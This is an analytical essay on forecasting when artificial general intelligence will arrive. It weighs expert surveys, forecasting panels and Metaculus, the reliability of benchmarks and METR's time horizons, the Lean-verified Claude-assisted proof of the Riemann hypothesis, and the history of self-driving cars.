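Anyone who quotes 2042 alone is using only the earlier of two answers from the same survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and giving a range instead of a single year. On the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is much closer to what the respondents believed than the single year 2047.

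### Who replies

A response rate of 10% raises the concern that only people with strong views about AI answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. In the survey's defence, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents were paid, which should attract people with no particular interest in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Those who had hardly thought about such machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

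That is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the dates are representative. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so their underrepresentation would make the combined date slightly too late. The survey probably also misses many people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. If those people expect AGI sooner than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, missing them also makes the combined date too late.

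Grace's group calls the forecast dates rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. But they are good evidence that researchers as a group have not ruled out human-level AI within a few decades, and that they disagree widely.

### A question about scaling

Sceptics often cite another survey, from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

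The question had no date, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of experts think AGI is far off, though some people repeat it that way. It also didn't cover whether current approaches would succeed with one or two new ideas added, or how soon those ideas might come. A respondent who expected a breakthrough in 2027 and AGI in 2028 should have answered "unlikely", and so should one who expected neither this century. Respondents may also have disagreed, as Marcus and Pachocki do, about what counts as scaling.

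Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 52.4% thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These last three groups add up to 66%, so at least 18% of the sample must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

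The poll was too small to represent the views of the whole field. Its definition of AGI was also fairly easy to meet, since a system only had to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it had not been trained for.

### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions each month to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. A group of "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records on questions about world events, answers the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the project. The paper's co-authors include Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified superforecasters.

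In April and May 2026 the panel gave dates for AGI under the institute's strict definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, both on the assumption that AGI would exist before 2100. The median probability that it would was 80% in both groups.

To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply:

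chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). They put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, which implies an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Still, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence, and "experts think AGI is 24 years away" omits the 20% chance they gave it by 2039.

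Nobody can look up whether AGI exists, so the institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that it did. This meant panellists were partly forecasting one another's opinions, which in an earlier round had led to a dispute about what the answers meant. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post announcing the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. A reader objected that the question had instead asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for events. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

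The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 higher in spring 2026 than in summer 2025. On the ten-point scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals' ratings hardly changed.

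Forecasters on Metaculus, the best-known open platform, expect general AI much sooner. In late July 2026, their median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and their median for a "weakly general" one was August 2028. To count as general, a system must hold up in a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. This test is easier than the panel's definition in most respects, since it doesn't require the system to perform any occupation, but assembling the car requires a robot.

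In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put artificial general intelligence about fifty years away. By December 2024 the median had fallen to 2031, according to Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It moved slightly later over the next year and a half, so the wait stayed at around six years.

Both the panel and this reading of Metaculus came before the events of autumn 2026. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected recent statements from well-known forecasters. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that progress was at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. He now thought that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would happen in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave similarly urgent warnings.

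Much of their alarm followed a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic withheld the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The warnings also aren't independent. Mother Jones describes a small world of people who share many premises, and reports that Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Their change of mind is a reason to treat the spring medians as out of date, but the new warnings shouldn't each count as separate evidence.

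### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2050, but forecasters of the same kind have made many predictions about AI test scores, and some of these can now be compared with the actual results.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of scores on several benchmarks from people with good forecasting records. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, about what the forecasters had expected for June 2025.

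They also forecast too low a score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, expecting 57.1% when the best system scored 67.5%. They were slightly too high on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. Their underestimates were limited to language models answering exam questions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. In 2025 the institute compared the forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on the AI questions.

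| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school pupils. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own.

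A forecaster who gives something a 2.3% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, because about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent surprises would be, because better language models caused all of them. Superforecasters did worse than experts in every row of the table. They are skilled partly because they assume that things will change slowly, which helps on most questions about world events but leads them astray on a technology that is improving fast.

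Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their own forecasts of the Olympiad in late 2021, during an argument about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. Both thought an AI would probably not be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025, but one was. Yudkowsky, who expected leaps, put the chance at no less than 16%, and Christiano, who expected gradual progress, put it at 8%.

Yudkowsky gave this result twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should double the odds that a neutral observer gives to Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, a modest change from 50% to 67%. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper, usually the sixth, and neither company's model solved it. The result is even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the two men disagreed about how gradual progress would be, and someone who expects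 gradual progress can still expect it to be fast.

The 2026 panel made a similar error, which became apparent within weeks. METR measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, already close to both year-end forecasts.

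### From test scores to AGI

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress on tests may also be underestimating progress toward AGI, but by how much depends on whether they misjudged only the tests or every stage. Suppose, with invented dates, that a forecaster in 2021 expected machines to do well on mathematics tests in 2025 and to reach AGI in 2045, after another twenty years of work on reliability and learning on the job. The machines did well on the tests in 2022. If she was wrong only about the tests, her date for AGI moves to 2042. If she overestimated the time for every stage by the same factor of four, the remaining twenty years shrink to five and AGI arrives in 2027.

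The argument for a large correction is that the errors may have a common cause. People judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person, or by how slow progress has been so far, and both habits would also distort a date for AGI. The surveys suggest that researchers have been slow to adjust. Their estimate of when machines will be able to do all tasks moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and another five years earlier by the next round. Forecasters who expect their estimate to be earlier next year should move it earlier now, because a forecast should already reflect what they expect to learn.

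Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. Epoch AI's respondents were almost exactly right about mathematics in 2025 and too optimistic about coding. Forecasters who had seen AI do well on the MATH benchmark earlier than predicted seem to have adjusted their expectations, at least for similar tests. After 2024, the Metaculus date for AGI also moved later, so nobody could have assumed that the next revision would be earlier.

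When AI passes a test earlier than forecast, the test may also have been easier than it looked. In 2021 many people would have guessed that a machine that could win Olympiad gold could also handle ordinary office work. A year after the gold medals, a newer model still needed three hours of Halperin's supervision to move his playlists. The Olympiad result was a reason to expect more from AI, but also to lower expectations of what a system that wins a gold medal can do.

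The Forecasting Research Institute's check of the 2022 tournament found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about long-run risk, so the most accurate forecasters offered no shared long-run view for others to adopt. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey also made forecasts that can soon be checked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch, fine-tune a language model unaided and write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's.

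How far to correct the panel's date depends mostly on the word "every" in its definition, which requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. That will take as long as the slowest occupation does, whereas record test scores come from the subjects where AI is improving fastest. Forecasters could have predicted progress in mathematics years too late and still be right about the last occupation. Their missed forecasts are more relevant to a definition that requires AI to do only most cognitive tasks, under laboratory conditions, and it is reasonable to expect such a system well before 2050.

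## Demonstrations, test scores and signs named in advance

A record score should change a forecast only if it measures what it appears to measure, and that depends largely on who set the conditions. A company showing its own model can often choose the task, the number of attempts, the software used with the model and the publication date. The more of these it chooses, the more likely it is to get an impressive result, whether or not artificial general intelligence is near.

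### How much the presenter controls

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a man's hands through a camera and chat with him about what it saw. It commented on a duck while he was still drawing it and recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors. Google had actually given the model still pictures and typed prompts, one of which hinted that the hand shapes were a game. A note with the video said that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but viewers could not tell that no live conversation had taken place. Gemini could interpret the pictures, but Google's editing added the speed and the apparent grasp of moving images that made the video so impressive.

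A hand-picked demonstration can mislead even if it is unedited. A model that succeeds at a task once in twenty tries, on average, has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty tries. A company can publish one success in full, and a viewer who doesn't know about the other attempts will think the model is far more reliable than it is.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a company can't choose which examples to show. It can still read the questions beforehand, run the test itself and report only the benchmarks on which its model did well. It has less control over a hidden test, where outsiders keep the questions and run the model.

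An unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer to leak, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who presents it. But the company still chooses which results to announce, so if a model tries a thousand open problems and solves three, the public hears about the three. Some open problems are also easier than their reputation suggests. When language models proved a few conjectures from a famous list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Quattrociocchi and colleagues objected that some problems on the list had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. Naming the problem before anyone knows whether a machine can solve it avoids this kind of selection.

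### Leaked questions and faulty ones

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that developers now train more often on the benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them, because so much money depends on the scores. They cite medical tests on which models gave correct answers even when key information was missing, but gave unstable answers after small changes to the questions. A model that can diagnose a patient without the necessary information is probably relying on some pattern in the test.

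Testing a system on new questions rules out memorisation, but it doesn't establish general ability. In a 1964 experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. The pigeons had learned the category, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test used in many of the forecasts above, consists of 500 real software faults, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

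Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an excellent programmer could score well below 100%. A model can pass a faulty test by remembering the original repair, including details that the question never asked for. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might reflect better memory instead of better programming. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey overestimated the 2025 score on this benchmark, and they may have misjudged the test as much as the models.

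### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model, called a harness, gives it tasks, stores its notes and passes on its actions. Changing the harness changed the score of GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted September's declarations of AGI, by 37 points.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tested Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in small, unfamiliar, game-like worlds without instructions. The model has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, all leading models scored below 1%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter".

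Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9% with the adapter, which preserves its reasoning from one request to the next using a feature that OpenAI designed. When Astra chooses its tenth move with the adapter, it still has its reasoning from the first nine. The higher score therefore measures Astra together with OpenAI's system for preserving reasoning.

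People who call the lower figure unfair argue that OpenAI built Astra to work with its reasoning saved, so taking that away is like making someone play a game while forgetting her plan after every move. Defenders of the standard harness reply that if each company brought its own software, nobody could tell whether a high score came from a better model or better software, and some companies might add help tailored to the test. Both arguments are sound. The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher one is better evidence of what an AI system can now do, and definitions of AGI are usually about systems.

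Astra also learned quickly. The foundation found that it needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels.

Even so, ARC Prize warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. It designed the benchmark to measure progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently, and a perfect score means only that the benchmark can no longer detect further progress. The game worlds are small, and a mistake in them harms nobody. Most jobs last longer and have less definite goals. OpenAI's own results for Astra included 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. People might find those tests hard too, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but Astra still failed at many tasks much closer to paid work than a puzzle game is.

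### Extending the trend: METR's time horizon

Arguments that AGI is near often depend more on how fast scores are rising than on the latest score. Most benchmarks are poor at tracking this trend because their scores stop at 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, because a task can always be longer.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and they range from seconds to many hours. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

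chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and found a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the curve implies a success rate of about 91% on one-hour tasks and 24% on 64-hour tasks. A headline claiming that AI can do two days' work would therefore be based on a 50% success rate. That rate can still be useful when mistakes are easy to spot, since the user can try again, but it is much less useful when finding a mistake takes as long as doing the work.

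In METR's original 2025 paper, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An update in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by other groups were around four months. Extrapolations depend heavily on which doubling time is used. The table shows how long it would take to go from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, which requires about 3.4 doublings.

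| Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 |
| 4 months | 14 months | Spring 2027 |
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It needs many tasks near the length at which a model fails half the time, and it has few that long, so the result depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, that is only about five weeks of progress, so this error hardly affects the dates. The lack of long tasks is more serious because METR could not tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

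A model with a one-month horizon would not necessarily be able to replace an employee for a month. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with results a computer can score. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the problem. When METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a piece of software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same faults. At those rates, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take someone who knew the software between one and three hours.

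The trend is good evidence that models will soon handle longer software tasks, because it has continued through several generations of models. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since nobody knows what task length would be enough or whether the trend also holds for work without a clear score.

### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who would like a simpler sign should not expect an event after which every reasonable person would agree that AGI was close.

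Yudkowsky began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only 10% of the real subjects did. They saw calm faces and decided that nothing was wrong, or at least that they would look foolish if they made a fuss. In his view, a fire alarm works because everyone hears it, so everyone knows that leaving the building is now socially acceptable. It gives people little new information about the fire.

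He thought no achievement in AI would have this effect. After each one, respected researchers would explain, often correctly, why it wasn't general intelligence, and would stay calm because their colleagues were calm. He described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a long silence, one panellist named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the two years ran out.

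If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of agreement among experts offers almost no reassurance. Experts would disagree if AGI were two years away and also if it were fifty years away, so their disagreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For the same reason, it is no evidence that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky did not claim in the essay that it was.

### When the goalposts move

AI researchers have long complained that sceptics move the goalposts. A critic says that a machine can't really think until it can do a particular task, and when a machine does it, the critic says that the task never required thinking. The complaint is often fair. The AGI Society lists tests that people have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Models have passed some of these tests, but the argument continues.

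However, a machine can pass a test because the test was bad. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was also generally intelligent. He had named a sign in advance, and it turned out to be wrong. Deep Blue won by examining around 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. Turing's test has a similar problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported to have passed by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and patchy knowledge.

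A sceptic who changes the standard after a machine passes a test has learned something about the test. The change is more convincing if he can name the shortcut that let a limited machine pass, as anyone could with Deep Blue, than if he only says that the task turned out not to need intelligence. If he would find a reason to reject any result, we learn nothing from his rejection.

The bet between Marcus and Brundage is one remedy, because it fixed the standard before the results came in. Its ten varied tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. According to the AGI Society, the two men agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A system that excels at only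 one kind of task can't reach that threshold.

The bet still requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, or whether a discovery in mathematics is worthy of a Nobel prize, which has no mathematics category. And if AI managed seven tasks, Marcus would win even though the result would have astonished most people in 2024. But neither man can quietly change what he said would count.

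### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a better candidate than chess for a sign named in advance. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays very close to the best estimates. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

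In August 2026, Howlett's Scientific American article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of proofs, including one of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version. Experts worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao considered it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. But he predicted only that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

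On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude for about six weeks. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The code also covers a more general form of the hypothesis.

Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relays Alpöge's account that he made the discovery late on 15 November and then asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it so close to the listing. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but wrote that he could not bear to wait longer. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Mint's summary of Bloomberg's report.

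The suspicion was reasonable, because an employee of a newly listed company had announced a success for its product, and its shareholders stood to gain if buyers were impressed. But a company that wanted to raise the price of its initial offering would have preferred the news to come out a few days earlier. Neither point establishes whether the proof is correct, and within a day people could find that out without relying on motives.

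### What the checkers checked

Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. For example, an author might define a term so that a statement labelled "Riemann hypothesis" is trivial. In December 2025 a contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean's users, recalled that the community had quickly found many ways to cheat a proposed system for verified proofs. Other contributors wanted a reliable tool for comparing a proof with its intended theorem to be ready before anyone needed it.

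On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, applied them to Alpöge's code and published the answers in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

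- Is the statement right? Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. He did not write his own.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in his code with Mathlib's and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

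Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how one program can check another without circularity. Claude produces text statistically and makes mistakes, whereas Lean's core is a small program that tests each step against fixed rules. That core has had bugs, but several versions written separately by different people are unlikely to share the same one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of something odd was approximately zero.

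The proof has since become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published versions of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Around the beginning of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported some technical quibbles but no documented error that would refute the proof. There are also longer reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, but AI wrote much of them and no independent human review of them is complete.

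The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that they require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge therefore could not receive the money before late 2028, even if nobody found a fault in the proof.

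### How much of it was Claude

Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the axioms. It does not record who had the ideas, how many attempts failed or what the computing cost. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge in their statement but do not mention Claude.

Most of what outsiders know about Claude's part comes from Alpöge, and not every detail in his note was reliable. He wrote that a version of the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. Three days later he admitted that it was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The page count and his description of the collaboration were among the few claims in the announcement that readers could not check.

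By that account, Alpöge chose the approach. He saw that two ideas from a much simpler setting might work together and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then made a long series of advances that amazed him. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

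Alpöge's admission that he had not mastered much of the mathematics in his own proof is evidence that Claude played a large role. He could hardly have supplied arguments that he did not understand. He also had little reason to invent the admission, since it hurt his standing with his colleagues. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. It is unclear how far Claude would have got without a first-rate mathematician to guide it.

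A human may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked alone on a different approach for almost 12 years. His unfinished draft of more than 900 pages became public on the same day. Conrad, who once supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and saw no major gaps, though Masullo says it is not ready for submission. If his argument holds, one exceptional person could have proved the hypothesis, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed.

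### From one proof to general ability

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance "as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A canary can warn people who are paying attention without making everyone agree, so it isn't quite a fire alarm. Still, his claim about signs is bolder than the one he made in 2017.

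The best-known early mention is weaker evidence than he implies. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the problem's symbolic importance partly to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing material to do it. His story shows how a machine could pursue a harmless goal in a disastrous way, but it does not imply that any machine able to find a proof would be close to superintelligence.

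In March 2026, Tao had given a more useful reason to treat the problem as a sign. He said that mathematicians prize it partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Rubinstein's explanation appears to describe such a connection, between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves and theta functions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said that models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques on the Erdős problems. The apparent connection makes that criticism harder to repeat for this problem, which is also well known.

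In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) predicts that people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps their hardest mental activity. He compares it to "Move 37", the strange and brilliant move with which DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised experts at the board game Go in 2016. The comparison also suggests caution, because AlphaGo was far better than any human at Go but had no other skill. Claude can do many other things, but its success in mathematics might still depend on features of the subject that most other work lacks.

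The most important of these features is probably the checker. A model working in Lean can try a step, have it checked immediately and try again, thousands of times, without human review. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI, however, considers the possibility that such a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

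Both could be right. Many programming tasks have automatic tests, and part of AI research consists of lowering a number that a computer can measure. Other parts, such as deciding which experiment deserves a month of scarce computing time, have no such measure. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI will improve quickly at work that can be checked easily and reliably. It is much weaker evidence about jobs in which people disagree about what a good result is or learn only years later whether they got one.

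Forecasters were surprised. The Metaculus forecast for a proof stood at 2035 just before the announcement, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users rarely update their predictions, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude itself gave a probability of 0.05% when a user asked about a proof in the following 40 days. Within a week of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction.

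How far a surprising result should move a forecast of AGI depends on how much more likely the result was if AGI is near than if it is not. In an invented example, an AI proof in 2026 had a 5% chance if AGI was less than five years away and a 1% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 5, which raises a 10% probability that AGI is that close to 36%. If the first figure were 2%, the proof would be almost as surprising, but the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise only to 18%. The choice between 5% and 2% depends on how closely mathematical ability correlates with the other abilities that AGI requires.

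People who had already raised their estimates after the Olympiad medals and the quasi-Riemann result should also raise them less in response to the proof. All three results came from the same rapid improvement in mathematical reasoning, so they are far from independent evidence. A system that did equally well at a task with no answer to check would provide a new kind of evidence.

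## Systems in everyday use: self-driving cars and radiology

Many people distrust test scores and won't believe that a technology is near until it is in everyday use. They usually cite self-driving cars and the reading of medical scans. In both, machines did the central task impressively years before anyone could rely on them, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists.

### Long drives, and what they left out

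In 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake themselves. The same year, a Mercedes that Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich had fitted with cameras and computers drove to Denmark and back. It controlled its speed as well as its steering, reached 175 km/h and covered about 95% of the distance without help.

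The last few per cent took longer than the few years a passenger in either car might have guessed. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020.

A researcher at the wheel safely handled the missing 1.8% of the American trip, about 50 miles. With no driver to take over, a failure on any of those miles could kill someone, so a taxi company has to deal with nearly all the situations that cause such failures before it can sell its first ride. Each of these situations is rare, and they are hard to list in advance. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, entered flooded streets, shut down during a power cut and snarled traffic during a fireworks display.

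Driverless cars also change who is liable for a crash. When a human driver hurts someone, that driver and an insurer usually pay. A company that runs driverless cars is responsible for every car it operates, and one bad crash can threaten the whole business.

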